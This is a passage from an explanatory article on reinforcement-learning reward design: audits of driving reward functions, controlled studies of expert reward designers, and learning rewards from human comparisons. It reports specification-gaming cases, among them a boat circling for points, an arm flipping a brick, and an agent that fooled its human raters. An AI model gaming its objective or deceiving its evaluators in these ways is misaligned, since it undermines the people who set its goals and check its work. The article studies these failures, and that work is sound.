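To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues had to guess some route lengths and speeds, though they expect other reasonable guesses would give the same qualitative results. They also left out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. Discounting wouldn't have improved the results for the seven reward functions, because the crash comes at the end of the drive, and a discount shrinks its penalty more than the reward the car has already collected.

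All nine reward functions rank a successful trip highest, so a well-trained agent would still try to arrive safely, but the wrong ranking matters when it can't. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives the example of a stationary obstacle that blocks the road. If the car loses reward for every moment of delay, it can eventually lose more by waiting than by driving into the obstacle.

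### From a collision penalty to kilometres per collision

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still favour very dangerous driving. To measure how much danger, Knox and colleagues used the continuity axiom of utility theory. If arriving is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than crashing, there is some chance of success p at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

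G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This p is the indifference point. With any higher chance of success, the reward function ranks driving above staying parked. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashing trip itself covers half the route, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

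Suppose a made-up reward function gives 1 per kilometre and −50 for a collision, and every trip is 10 km long. A successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash halfway 5 − 50 = −45. Driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of a successful trip is 45/55, or about 0.82, which means 4.5 successful trips per crash. Those trips cover 45 km and the crashing trip adds 5 km, which makes 50 km per collision.

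The answer matches the penalty because, with a penalty of C, trips of length L and a reward of 1 per kilometre, p/(1 − p) equals C/L − 0.5, and substituting this into the formula gives C kilometres. A designer who sets the penalty at −50 has therefore decided, probably without realising it, that driving is worthwhile as long as the car crashes less than once every 50 km. The penalty is much easier to judge in this form.

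Only two of the nine published reward functions ranked the three outcomes correctly, so only those two had an indifference point. It was 0.11 km per collision for the intersection reward and about 1 km for the other, which came from a paper on driving through crowds. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States, including an estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 that multiplied the age group's crash risk by 37. None of the nine required safer driving than this estimate. Even the strictest would permit a crash rate 2,000 times as high. To match the estimate, the made-up reward function would need a collision penalty of roughly 2,000 instead of 50.

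The comparison with human drivers is rough because the human figures leave out crashes not reported to the police and average over all kinds of road, while the intersection task is a single turn about 20 metres long. But the intersection reward gives setting off and waiting the same value when about one turn in six ends in a crash, which would be hard to defend on any road.

Learning the weights from comparisons would probably have prevented the crudest of these errors. A person who saw both trips would presumably choose the parked car, and the algorithm would raise the collision penalty until that trip had the higher return. But in the made-up example, any penalty above 5 would do that. For the algorithm to learn a penalty near 2,000, people would have to choose between risks, as in the lotteries that Skalse and colleagues describe, such as between a car service that crashes once every 1,000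 km and no service at all.

Designers set all nine reward functions by hand, so the audit provides no direct evidence about learned ones. Knox and colleagues note that a learned reward is hard to evaluate when nobody knows the true one, and suggest applying the same tests to learned rewards.

### Why designers keep collision penalties low

Designers have a reason for setting low collision penalties, which Knox and colleagues raise as an objection to their own test. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if the penalty is high, it correctly learns that it isn't safe enough to drive, stops moving and never gets the practice it needs. In the made-up example, an agent that crashes once per kilometre would have to become 2,000 times safer before driving was worthwhile with a collision penalty of 2,000.

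Knox and colleagues reply that designers can avoid this problem by starting from a reasonably good policy or by using explicit, careful shaping. They also point out that no single lenient penalty would work throughout training. A penalty low enough for a beginner to keep driving is too low for a competent driver, so it would have to rise as the agent improves. The true reward function shouldn't change this way, since people don't become more tolerant of crashes because the agent drives badly.

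Knox and colleagues propose fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, starting training with a much smaller one, and gradually raising it to the true value. The best policy at the end of training is then the best one under the true reward function. They left it to later researchers to show that agents can learn to drive this way.

### The eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues recommend eight checks for any reward function, including comparing the order of two trips and calculating indifference points. A function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, but failing any of the last four is only a warning.

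1. The reward includes shaping with no guarantee that it is safe.
2. The reward function and people disagree about which of two trajectories is better.
3. The indifference point implies more or less risk than people would accept.
4. Trained agents repeatedly do something undesirable that the reward encourages.
5. The reward omits something that matters, such as the passengers' experience.
6. Two features measure the same thing. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs, for example, both count damage to the car.
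7. The designer tuned the reward by trial and error.
8. The published description of the task is incomplete.

A learning algorithm can also change a reward function that passes these checks. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about clipping, which replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the limits are −1 and 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision shrinks to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

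The features can be flawed too. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the share of the route the car completes. By this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much prefer the taxi that cancels, but no weight on this feature can produce that preference.

They also suggest avoiding weights altogether by expressing every feature in money. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A price like this comes from outside the training loop, so the designer has less reason to adjust it until a particular agent performs well. Other features, such as a passenger's fear, would still be difficult to price.

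Abouelazm and colleagues found similar problems in their 2024 review. Most of the reward functions they reviewed added terms together without weights, and others used hand-tuned weights. Nine papers left out comfort. Many applied the same penalty to a minor scrape as to hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The review is only partly independent confirmation, because it includes at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely. It also didn't repeat the comparison between crashing and staying parked.

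Abouelazm and colleagues consider the eight checks hard to apply by hand, since nobody can check every traffic situation for undesired incentives, and they call for automatic tests. The seven failures in nine come from an arbitrary selection of research papers from 2017 to 2020, nearly all about simulated driving. Serious errors got past both authors and reviewers in these papers, but the result is not an error rate for reward functions in general.

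### The boat that never finished

The audit examined reward functions without training any agents on them, whereas case reports start with an agent that has already done something strange. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

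The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each pass for just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

The reward had no term for completing the course, so nothing offset the incentive to hit targets. It needed another feature, such as distance along the course, rather than a different weight on target hits.

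OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but reported no test of this. The length of the clips shown to raters would probably have mattered, because in clips of one or two seconds, the length Christiano and colleagues used, a rater could see the boat hit a target without noticing that it was circling.

### The arm that flipped the brick

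In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues used hand-set reward weights to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore added rewards for earlier stages. The published reward function gives 0.125 when the arm's fingers are close to the brick, 0.25 when the arm has lifted the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

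They describe three failures from the process of designing these rewards. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height, which the team had measured from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that this point was on the bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down, so the arm could collect the reward without grasping the brick. An algorithm that learned from people's comparisons of flipped and lifted bricks might have reduced the weight on this faulty measurement. But the arm would then have lost the guidance the grasping reward was meant to provide, so the real remedy was to measure the height correctly.

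In another failure, the arm picked up the brick and kept holding it. At the published values, a stacked brick earns four times as much reward as a held one, so an arm with enough time left does better by stacking. But the arm had to lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began, so it could discover this only after a period of lower reward. A reward function can therefore rank outcomes correctly and still leave the agent stuck, as happened with some of the Lunar Lander weights.

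The third failure was a grip that earned the rewards for reaching and grasping but was unsuitable for stacking.

Popov and colleagues eventually got the arm to learn the whole sequence by adding a reward that rose smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards the other one. They also found that the reward for the finished stack was enough on its own if each attempt began at a random point along a successful run by an already trained controller. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

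The boat and the brick are two of about 60 cases that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered by 2020 from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. The collection shows what forms such failures take but not how common they are, because people send in surprising failures and have no reason to report an agent that did what its designer wanted.

Not every case involves badly chosen weights. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. In another case, an agent fooled the people whose judgements had shaped its reward, so learning from human feedback doesn't always prevent these failures.

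### Hand-set weights that worked

OpenAI Five is a prominent success for hand-set weights. It plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that the system defeated the world champions, Team OG, on 13 April 2019, after ten months of training.

Each Dota hero's reward was a weighted sum of signals from the game, including gold, experience and health. Gold had a weight of 0.006 per unit and experience 0.002, so a unit of gold counted three times as much. Mathewson (2024) recounts in *The Reward Problem* that Dota experts chose the signals and weights at the start of the project, using their own judgement and experimental results. The team adjusted them only a handful of times after that.

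Each hero was rewarded for the change in its score since the previous moment, so losing health reduced the reward and regaining it added the same amount back. Apart from the effect of discounting, a hero couldn't gain reward by repeatedly getting hurt and healing, whereas the boat in CoastRunners could gain reward indefinitely by hitting the same three targets.

The OpenAI team also trained an agent that was rewarded only for winning and penalized for losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while partway through. The hand-set weights therefore helped mainly by speeding up learning. The designers could check those weights against a clear outcome, winning. Driving has no comparable final score, so a bad weight is harder to notice.

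The victory over Team OG is evidence that the agents did well on a task metric, but it doesn't show whether people liked how they played or whether they would have won sooner with reward weights learned from comparisons.

Mathewson also describes a racing agent that Sony AI trained to beat champion drivers at Gran Turismo. Its designers rewarded progress and penalised leaving the track, hitting walls and losing traction. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward for progress without the risk of a collision. The designers noticed this by watching the agent drive and corrected it by adding a reward for overtaking. Knox and colleagues had classed overtaking rewards in papers on road driving as shaping, but in a race, overtaking is part of the goal.

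## Controlled studies of experts who write reward functions

Published reward functions were designed for different tasks, so they don't show how well different teams would have done on the same task. A controlled study gives several designers one task with a known measure of success. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports such a study with 30 people. It also reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

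### A gridworld with four weights

The task in the study was Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. A run lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

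The designer sets four weights, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the weights that reproduce the task metric, along with those that participants P25 and P23 submitted.

| State | Task metric | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

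This is a clean test of hand-set weights because the list includes everything the task metric measures. Participants could have simply entered 0, 0, 1, 1, since every available algorithm could learn from those values, but 97% of them added shaping.

Seventeen of the 30 participants were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth qualified as an expert. Each person had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents during that time. The ten whose agents performed best earned a $10 bonus. On average, participants tried 4.1 different reward functions.

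Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function, using the discount factor its author had chosen, and checked whether an agent following that policy would eat as often as one following the best policy under the task metric. This separates a wrong reward function from an agent that failed to learn. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47% passed, so more than half of the experts had submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. After the first 12 participants struggled with a 6×6 grid, the researchers gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid, and eight of them still failed.

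### Why drinking forever pays

P25 ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, followed by being only hungry, being only thirsty, and being both. This ranking seems sensible for any single moment, but the agent adds up the rewards from every moment.

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine moves away, the greatest distance in the 4×4 grid. A trip to the food and back earns the following:

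- Nine moves out, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- n meals before thirst strikes: n × 1.0
- One last meal, during which thirst strikes: −0.35
- Nine moves back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1.0) = −9
- One drink: 0.3

The total is n − 6.35 over n + 20 steps. Drinking for the same number of steps earns 0.3n + 6, so the trip earns more only if the agent gets at least 18 meals. With a 10% chance of thirst at each step, it can expect nine. It also has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. The best policy under P25's weights is therefore to drink forever, which scores zero on the task metric.

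The 0.3 has the same flaw as the reward for keeping a bicycle upright, because the agent can collect it indefinitely without finishing anything. But setting it to zero wouldn't fix P25's reward function. A trip with nine meals would then return 9 − 0.35 − 9 = −0.35, slightly less than the zero the agent would get by staying at the water, because the penalties on the walk back cancel out the reward for the meals. P25 would also have had to lower the penalty for being hungry and thirsty. Another participant, P5, noticed this second problem while working and remarked that the agent was being punished on its way back to the water.

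P23's weights fail only in some layouts. By a rough calculation, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water earns an average of about 0.62 per step if they are three moves apart and 0.39 if they are nine apart, while staying at the water earns 0.5. The best policy therefore eats in the first layout and only drinks in the second. P23's submitted weights included a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, although P23 had said during the session that this was "not the way to go" because the agent would rather collect it at the water.

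Most participants (83%) chose weights by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this habit of judging states one at a time the main cause of the invalid reward functions. They note that non-experts who train agents by giving live feedback make the same mistake, so a reward learned from people's scores for single moments could have the same flaw. Comparing whole runs avoids the problem, because a person who sees one agent eat and another only drink doesn't have to assign a number to either state.

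### The same weights with a different algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested Knox and colleagues' objection that weights tuned by trial and error may suit only one algorithm. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. A reward function is overfitted if it beats an alternative with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

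In the first experiment, they let each of the four weights take one of nine values between −1 and 1. After removing combinations that obviously favoured drinking forever, they had 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did on the task metric over all of training. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents and ranked the reward functions again.

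A second experiment compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). These take longer to train, so the researchers used only 107 reward functions, all written by participants and valid in the easy layouts. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau-b correlation, which TAC also uses.

| Change between the two rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|
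| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 0.13 |
| Each of the other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on which of two reward functions is better about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing that one set of weights beat another at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore barely helps predict which will do better at 0.8.

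Some of this disagreement may be noise, because each score averages only ten agents, and if many reward functions perform about equally well, chance will reorder them. But noise doesn't explain the largest differences. The researchers retrained agents 1,000 times on the weights (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), in the order of the earlier table. At a discount factor of 0.8, the agents spent roughly seven times as many steps free of hunger as at 0.99. Other weights did well with DDQN and poorly with A2C, and that difference also appeared again in 30 new trials.

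To look for overfitting in the user study, Booth and colleagues selected the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward function clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. P20, for example, tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1) and later submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100). With DDQN, the first set kept the agent free of hunger for about 28 steps per run and the second for about 0.2. The ratios between the weights are fairly similar, but the second set is about 100 times as large. Multiplying every weight by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it can disrupt a learning algorithm whose settings suit smaller numbers.

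The figure of 15 in 22 depends on a rather generous definition of overfitting, which counted a participant if any earlier attempt won with any of three algorithms by at least four hunger-free steps per 200-step run. The participants were also competing to train the best agent with their own choice of algorithm, so it was reasonable for them to submit weights that suited only that algorithm. The 53% who submitted invalid reward functions are stronger evidence against hand-set weights, because those failures don't depend on how well any algorithm learns.

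The study did not compare the hand-set rewards with learned ones. Weights fitted to a fixed set of comparisons can't overfit to a learning algorithm in this way, because no agent trains on them until the fit is finished. For the same reason, the fit doesn't favour weights that an agent can easily learn from.

### Practitioners against an algorithm in Lunar Lander

Muslimani and colleagues made the most direct comparison of hand-set and learned weights in their Lunar Lander study. The participants were eleven practitioners who used reinforcement learning in their work and had a master's degree or a PhD. Each had to match the preferences of a domain expert, who mainly wanted the lander to touch down on the pad. The practitioners watched 15 of the 148 pairs of clips that the expert had compared.

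The researchers randomly assigned five practitioners to work unaided and six to receive TAC feedback. After every change of weights, both groups saw the return of each trajectory, so they could check pair by pair whether the expert's choice had the higher return. The second group also saw the TAC score. An algorithm learned weights from all 148 comparisons, running ten times with each of two losses from different random starting points. The researchers then trained agents on every set of weights and counted a landing as successful if at least one leg touched the pad.

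| Who or what set the weights | Average landing success | Individual results |
|---|---|---|
| Five practitioners, unaided | 0.20 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Six practitioners with TAC feedback | 0.63 | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1, 1 |
| Cross-entropy loss, ten fits | 0.50 | five at 0, five at 1 |
| Soft-TAC loss, ten fits | 0.70 | standard error 0.12 |
| The environment's own designed reward | 1.00 | standard error 0 |

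The individual results for cross-entropy follow from the published average of 0.50 and standard error of 0.167. Ten results between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if five are 0 and five are 1.

Some of the practitioners' failures were simple mistakes. Two practitioners, one in each group, put a positive weight on distance to the pad, which rewarded the lander for moving away. An unaided practitioner who had adjusted the weights 79 times gave 20 for a crash, 100 for a safe landing and 5 for every step with the side engine on. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, firing the side engine forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, so a lander that can stay in the air has little incentive to land. Agents trained on these three sets of weights never landed on the pad. All 20 learned sets, by contrast, penalised distance and crashes and rewarded safe landings, because the comparisons show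 which direction is better.

The group that received TAC feedback also reported a workload about 30% lower than the unaided group did on a standard questionnaire. That group made only slightly fewer tuning adjustments, an average of 44 compared with 50.

### The Soft-TAC loss

TAC itself is awkward to optimise, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the score exactly the same and gives an algorithm no hint about which way to move. Soft-TAC scores each pair on a smooth curve instead:

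loss = 1 − average of [ y × tanh(α(G(B) − G(A))) ]

Here y is 1 if the person chose B and −1 if the person chose A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A pair that the reward function orders correctly by a wide margin adds almost 0 to the loss, and one that it orders wrongly by a wide margin adds almost 2. As α grows, the curve approaches a step and the average approaches TAC. The experiments used α = 1.

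In the car example, the cross-entropy step multiplied the difference in features by 0.62. Soft-TAC instead multiplies it by 1 − tanh² of the gap in returns, a factor that shrinks quickly as the model's error grows.

| Margin by which the rejected trip scores higher | Multiplier under cross-entropy | Multiplier under Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

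Soft-TAC helps when a label is wrong. In a small demonstration, Muslimani and colleagues fitted one weight to five comparisons, one of them mislabelled. Under cross-entropy loss, the wrong label kept offsetting the four correct ones, and the weight hardly rose. Under Soft-TAC, the wrong label soon lost its influence, and the weight rose steadily to about 2.3. Without the mislabelled comparison, both losses recovered the right order.

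They also prove that mislabelling doesn't change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC, as α grows without limit. Let t be the value of the tanh term for the correct label. A correct label then costs 1 − t and a flipped one costs 1 + t. If a label flips with probability η, the expected cost is

(1 − η)(1 − t) + η(1 + t) = 1 − (1 − 2η)t

As long as η is below one half, a higher t still means a lower cost. The proof assumes that some available reward function satisfies every correct preference, and lets η differ from pair to pair.

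A disadvantage of Soft-TAC is that it can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled one that the current weights rank badly wrong. For example, the CARLA reward in the driving audit ranked a car that crashed halfway far above one that stayed parked. If an algorithm started from those weights and a person preferred the parked car, cross-entropy would make nearly the largest possible correction and Soft-TAC would make none. Muslimani and colleagues, who started from random weights rather than a designer's, found that Soft-TAC matched or beat cross-entropy in other simulated tasks too.

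### How far the Lunar Lander result goes

Soft-TAC weights did significantly better than the unaided practitioners' weights (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests) and about as well as those of the practitioners with TAC feedback. The appendix doesn't include this test for weights learned with cross-entropy, the standard loss. Applying the test to the individual results in the table gives a one-sided p of about 0.09 for cross-entropy against the unaided practitioners, before any correction. The contest therefore doesn't establish that the standard method of learning from preferences beats unaided experts. It also doesn't establish that Soft-TAC beats cross-entropy here, since that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

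The groups were also very small, with five and six people. The benefit of TAC feedback just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and one more success in the unaided group would probably have made it non-significant. The ten fits with each loss all used the same comparisons from one labeller, so they show how much the result varies with the random starting point and the training of the agent, but not how it would vary with another labeller. The labeller was one of the researchers, though the clips came without rewards or scores.

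The practitioners had less information than the algorithm did. They watched about a tenth of the pairs, and they couldn't train an agent and watch what it did, because training takes too long for an interactive session. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study could take this step, which is central to how designers usually work. A practitioner who had seen the lander fly away from the pad would probably have corrected the sign of the distance weight.

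The best weights in the contest were nevertheless hand-set. Agents trained with Lunar Lander's built-in reward function landed every time, even though its TAC was only 0.62, while the Soft-TAC fits scored between 0.81 and 0.88. This may be because its weights guide learning better. The distance feature measures the change in distance to the pad at each step, so rewarding it works much like potential-based shaping. The built-in reward weights this feature as heavily as a safe landing, whereas all 20 learned sets give it less than half the landing weight. The expert's preferences between flights don't show how much guidance an untrained lander needs.

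So the contest supports learning the weights over guessing them without training an agent, but it does not support replacing a designed reward that already works.

### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

P23's weights were right for one layout and wrong for another, which suggests interpreting a designer's weights as applying to the layouts the designer had in mind, instead of trusting them everywhere or discarding them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an inference method. Booth and colleagues see their own results as support for it.

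The method assumes that designers choose weights that produce good behaviour in the environments where they test them. It infers what they really want in three steps:

1. Work out how the robot would behave in the test environment under the designer's weights.
2. For each candidate set of true weights, calculate how good that behaviour would be, and treat the designer's choice as more probable the better the behaviour is. The probability is proportional to exp(β × true return), where β expresses how competent the designer is.
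3. Combine these probabilities with a prior, using Bayes' rule, to get a probability for each candidate. This requires dividing by a sum over all the weights the designer could have written, which is expensive because each of them requires solving a planning problem.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point for every step. In the test environment, the short route crosses five squares of grass, and a dirt route avoids the grass but takes three more steps. The designer's weights send the robot along the dirt. The dirt route is better by 2 points if the true reward includes a 1-point penalty for each square of grass, and worse by 3 if it has no grass penalty. If β is 1 and half of all possible weights lead to each route, the designer would choose weights that lead to the dirt route with probability 0.88 if the true reward penalizes grass and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the two possibilities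 were equally likely at first, the grass penalty is now about 95% likely.

If the test environment contains no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour there. The designer's choice of reward function is then equally probable whatever the true weight on lava is, so the robot learns nothing about that weight and should remain uncertain, even if the designer's function gives lava a weight of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning, in which the robot samples many plausible sets of weights and picks the route whose lowest reward across those sets is highest.

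In simulated grids, this robot mostly avoided lava that was absent from the training environment, while a robot that took the weights literally often drove into it. The method also worked when the robot had no feature for lava and saw only raw sensor readings, but it did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. But the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a linear reward and features that can express the true reward.

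No human designers took part in these experiments. The researchers picked the flawed weights themselves or drew them at random, and left tests with people to future work.

### Designing for one environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, did test a version of the method with people. Designers who must find one set of weights for several environments often fix the behaviour in one and break it in another. Ratner and colleagues let them write separate weights for each environment instead. The algorithm treats each set as independent evidence about the same true weights and multiplies the probabilities together:

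P(true weights | all designs) ∝ P(design 1 | true weights) × … × P(design N | true weights) × prior

The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution. If one room has a vase but no people and another has a person but no vase, the designer never has to weigh the two hazards against each other.

In the first study, 30 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk set weights for five small grids by moving sliders. In the second, 60 workers did the same for a simulated robot arm, with one weight each for the arm's closeness to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both the separate method and the usual joint one. To have a known answer, the researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. They scored the results by regret, the amount of true reward lost in environments that participants hadn't seen.

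On average across the two studies, separate design took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret. Participants also rated it as much easier, with an average score of 5.49 in the grid study, against 2.35 for joint design. To see whether the inference alone explained the improvement, Ratner and colleagues applied it to the jointly designed weights too. This lowered regret in the grid study, but separate design still did significantly better.

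Further studies in the grid world showed when the advantage shrinks:

- It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. In both cases the two methods performed about equally.
- It saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was still lower and the ratings were still better.
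- The reduction in regret was no longer significant when only a narrow range of weights produced the right path in each environment.

These workers were not reward designers, but they knew exactly which behaviour to aim for, so the studies show that people find it hard to turn even a known behaviour into weights that work everywhere. The studies don't compare separate design with asking people which of two paths is better.

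### Choosing the next environment to test

Both methods use whichever environments the designer considers. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the algorithm choose them. After each design, the algorithm updates its probabilities for the true weights. It then searches a sample of possible environments for the one where a new design would most reduce its uncertainty, and the designer then revises the weights for that environment. Plausible sets of weights usually imply different robot behavior there, so the current weights are likely to fail.

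He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward function had six weighted features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. When they simulated a designer whose true weights they knew, their method reached lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. One environment it proposed, which a search for crowded roads would have missed, was a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current weights caused a crash.

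They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed weights for the driving behaviour they personally preferred, over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. Since there was no known answer, He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Weights designed with their method caused the fewest violations on average in new environments. They show this in a graph, but the main text doesn't state the size of the difference or test its significance.

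The experts also watched how the car drove in each proposed environment under their current weights and rated its behaviour. Some of the drives they rated worst violated none of the seven criteria. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which the experts disliked but the violation count did not include.

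## Experiments scored against a known objective

He and Dragan's violation count left out the near-collisions that their experts disliked. Any formula can leave out something people care about, but most experiments on learned rewards still use one because it can score thousands of runs with little effort.

Researchers usually take a task that already has a hand-written reward function, treat that function as the true reward, and hide it from the agent, which learns from preferences instead. Either people compare clips after reading a description of the goal, or a program compares them using the true reward. The researchers then train one policy on a reward fitted to these preferences and another directly on the true reward, and score both on the true reward.

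The true reward in these experiments is itself a designed reward, which limits what they can show. A policy that is optimal for the true reward scores at least as high as any other by definition, so a policy trained on a learned reward can at best tie with it. The learned reward can win only when training falls short of the optimum and the learned reward happens to be easier to learn from. If the raters care about something that the true reward omits, including it may even lower the learned reward's score. These experiments therefore test whether preferences can convey an objective to an agent, not whether people like the objective. A learned reward can beat a designed one outright only if both are judged by some other measure, such as the landing rate in the Lunar Lander contest.

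### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments of this kind, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They first removed other clues to the goal. In the standard robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which hints to the agent that falling is a failure, so they made every run equally long and put a penalty for falling into the hidden reward instead. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games, along with the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

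Contractors made most of the comparisons, following written instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, and to use its height to settle near-ties. Because the contractors were applying someone else's objective, their labels are weak evidence of what they themselves would have wanted from the robot.

With 700 human comparisons per task, policies trained on the learned rewards nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that never made mistakes, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent got useful guidance sooner. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from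 half as useful as the program's to equally useful.

On one robot, Ant, the human comparisons did significantly better than the program's. The contractors were told to prioritize standing upright. The designed reward already included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful to the agent than the contractors' choices. This is a fairly direct case of comparisons expressing one incentive within a reward better than its designer had, but it rests on a single training run because the researchers ran each task only once with human labels.

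The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on the program's labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, got near it slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game usually did about as well as those trained on the program's labels or slightly worse, and often no better than agents trained on 40% fewer labels from the program. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

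In Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game score. The player scores by overtaking other cars, and an untrained agent acting at random hardly ever does, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The program's labels had the same problem because they came from the score. But the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which amounts to reward shaping.

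This result beats only what one algorithm achieved using the score. Christiano and colleagues note that it was about as good as what an earlier algorithm, DQN, had achieved from the score alone. A designer could also have added a bonus for closing in on the car ahead, but the contractors supplied it without anyone having to think of it in advance or choose its weight.

The researchers also trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, instead of which of two clips was better. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse, even though exact totals contain more information, probably because the rewards vary a lot in size, which makes the totals hard to fit. In the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

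### Hopper and Reacher with recorded ratings

A 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues also used Hopper, with a less favourable result. They fitted reward models to individual raters' judgements of Hopper and Reacher clips, trained policies on those models, and scored the policies on each environment's own reward.

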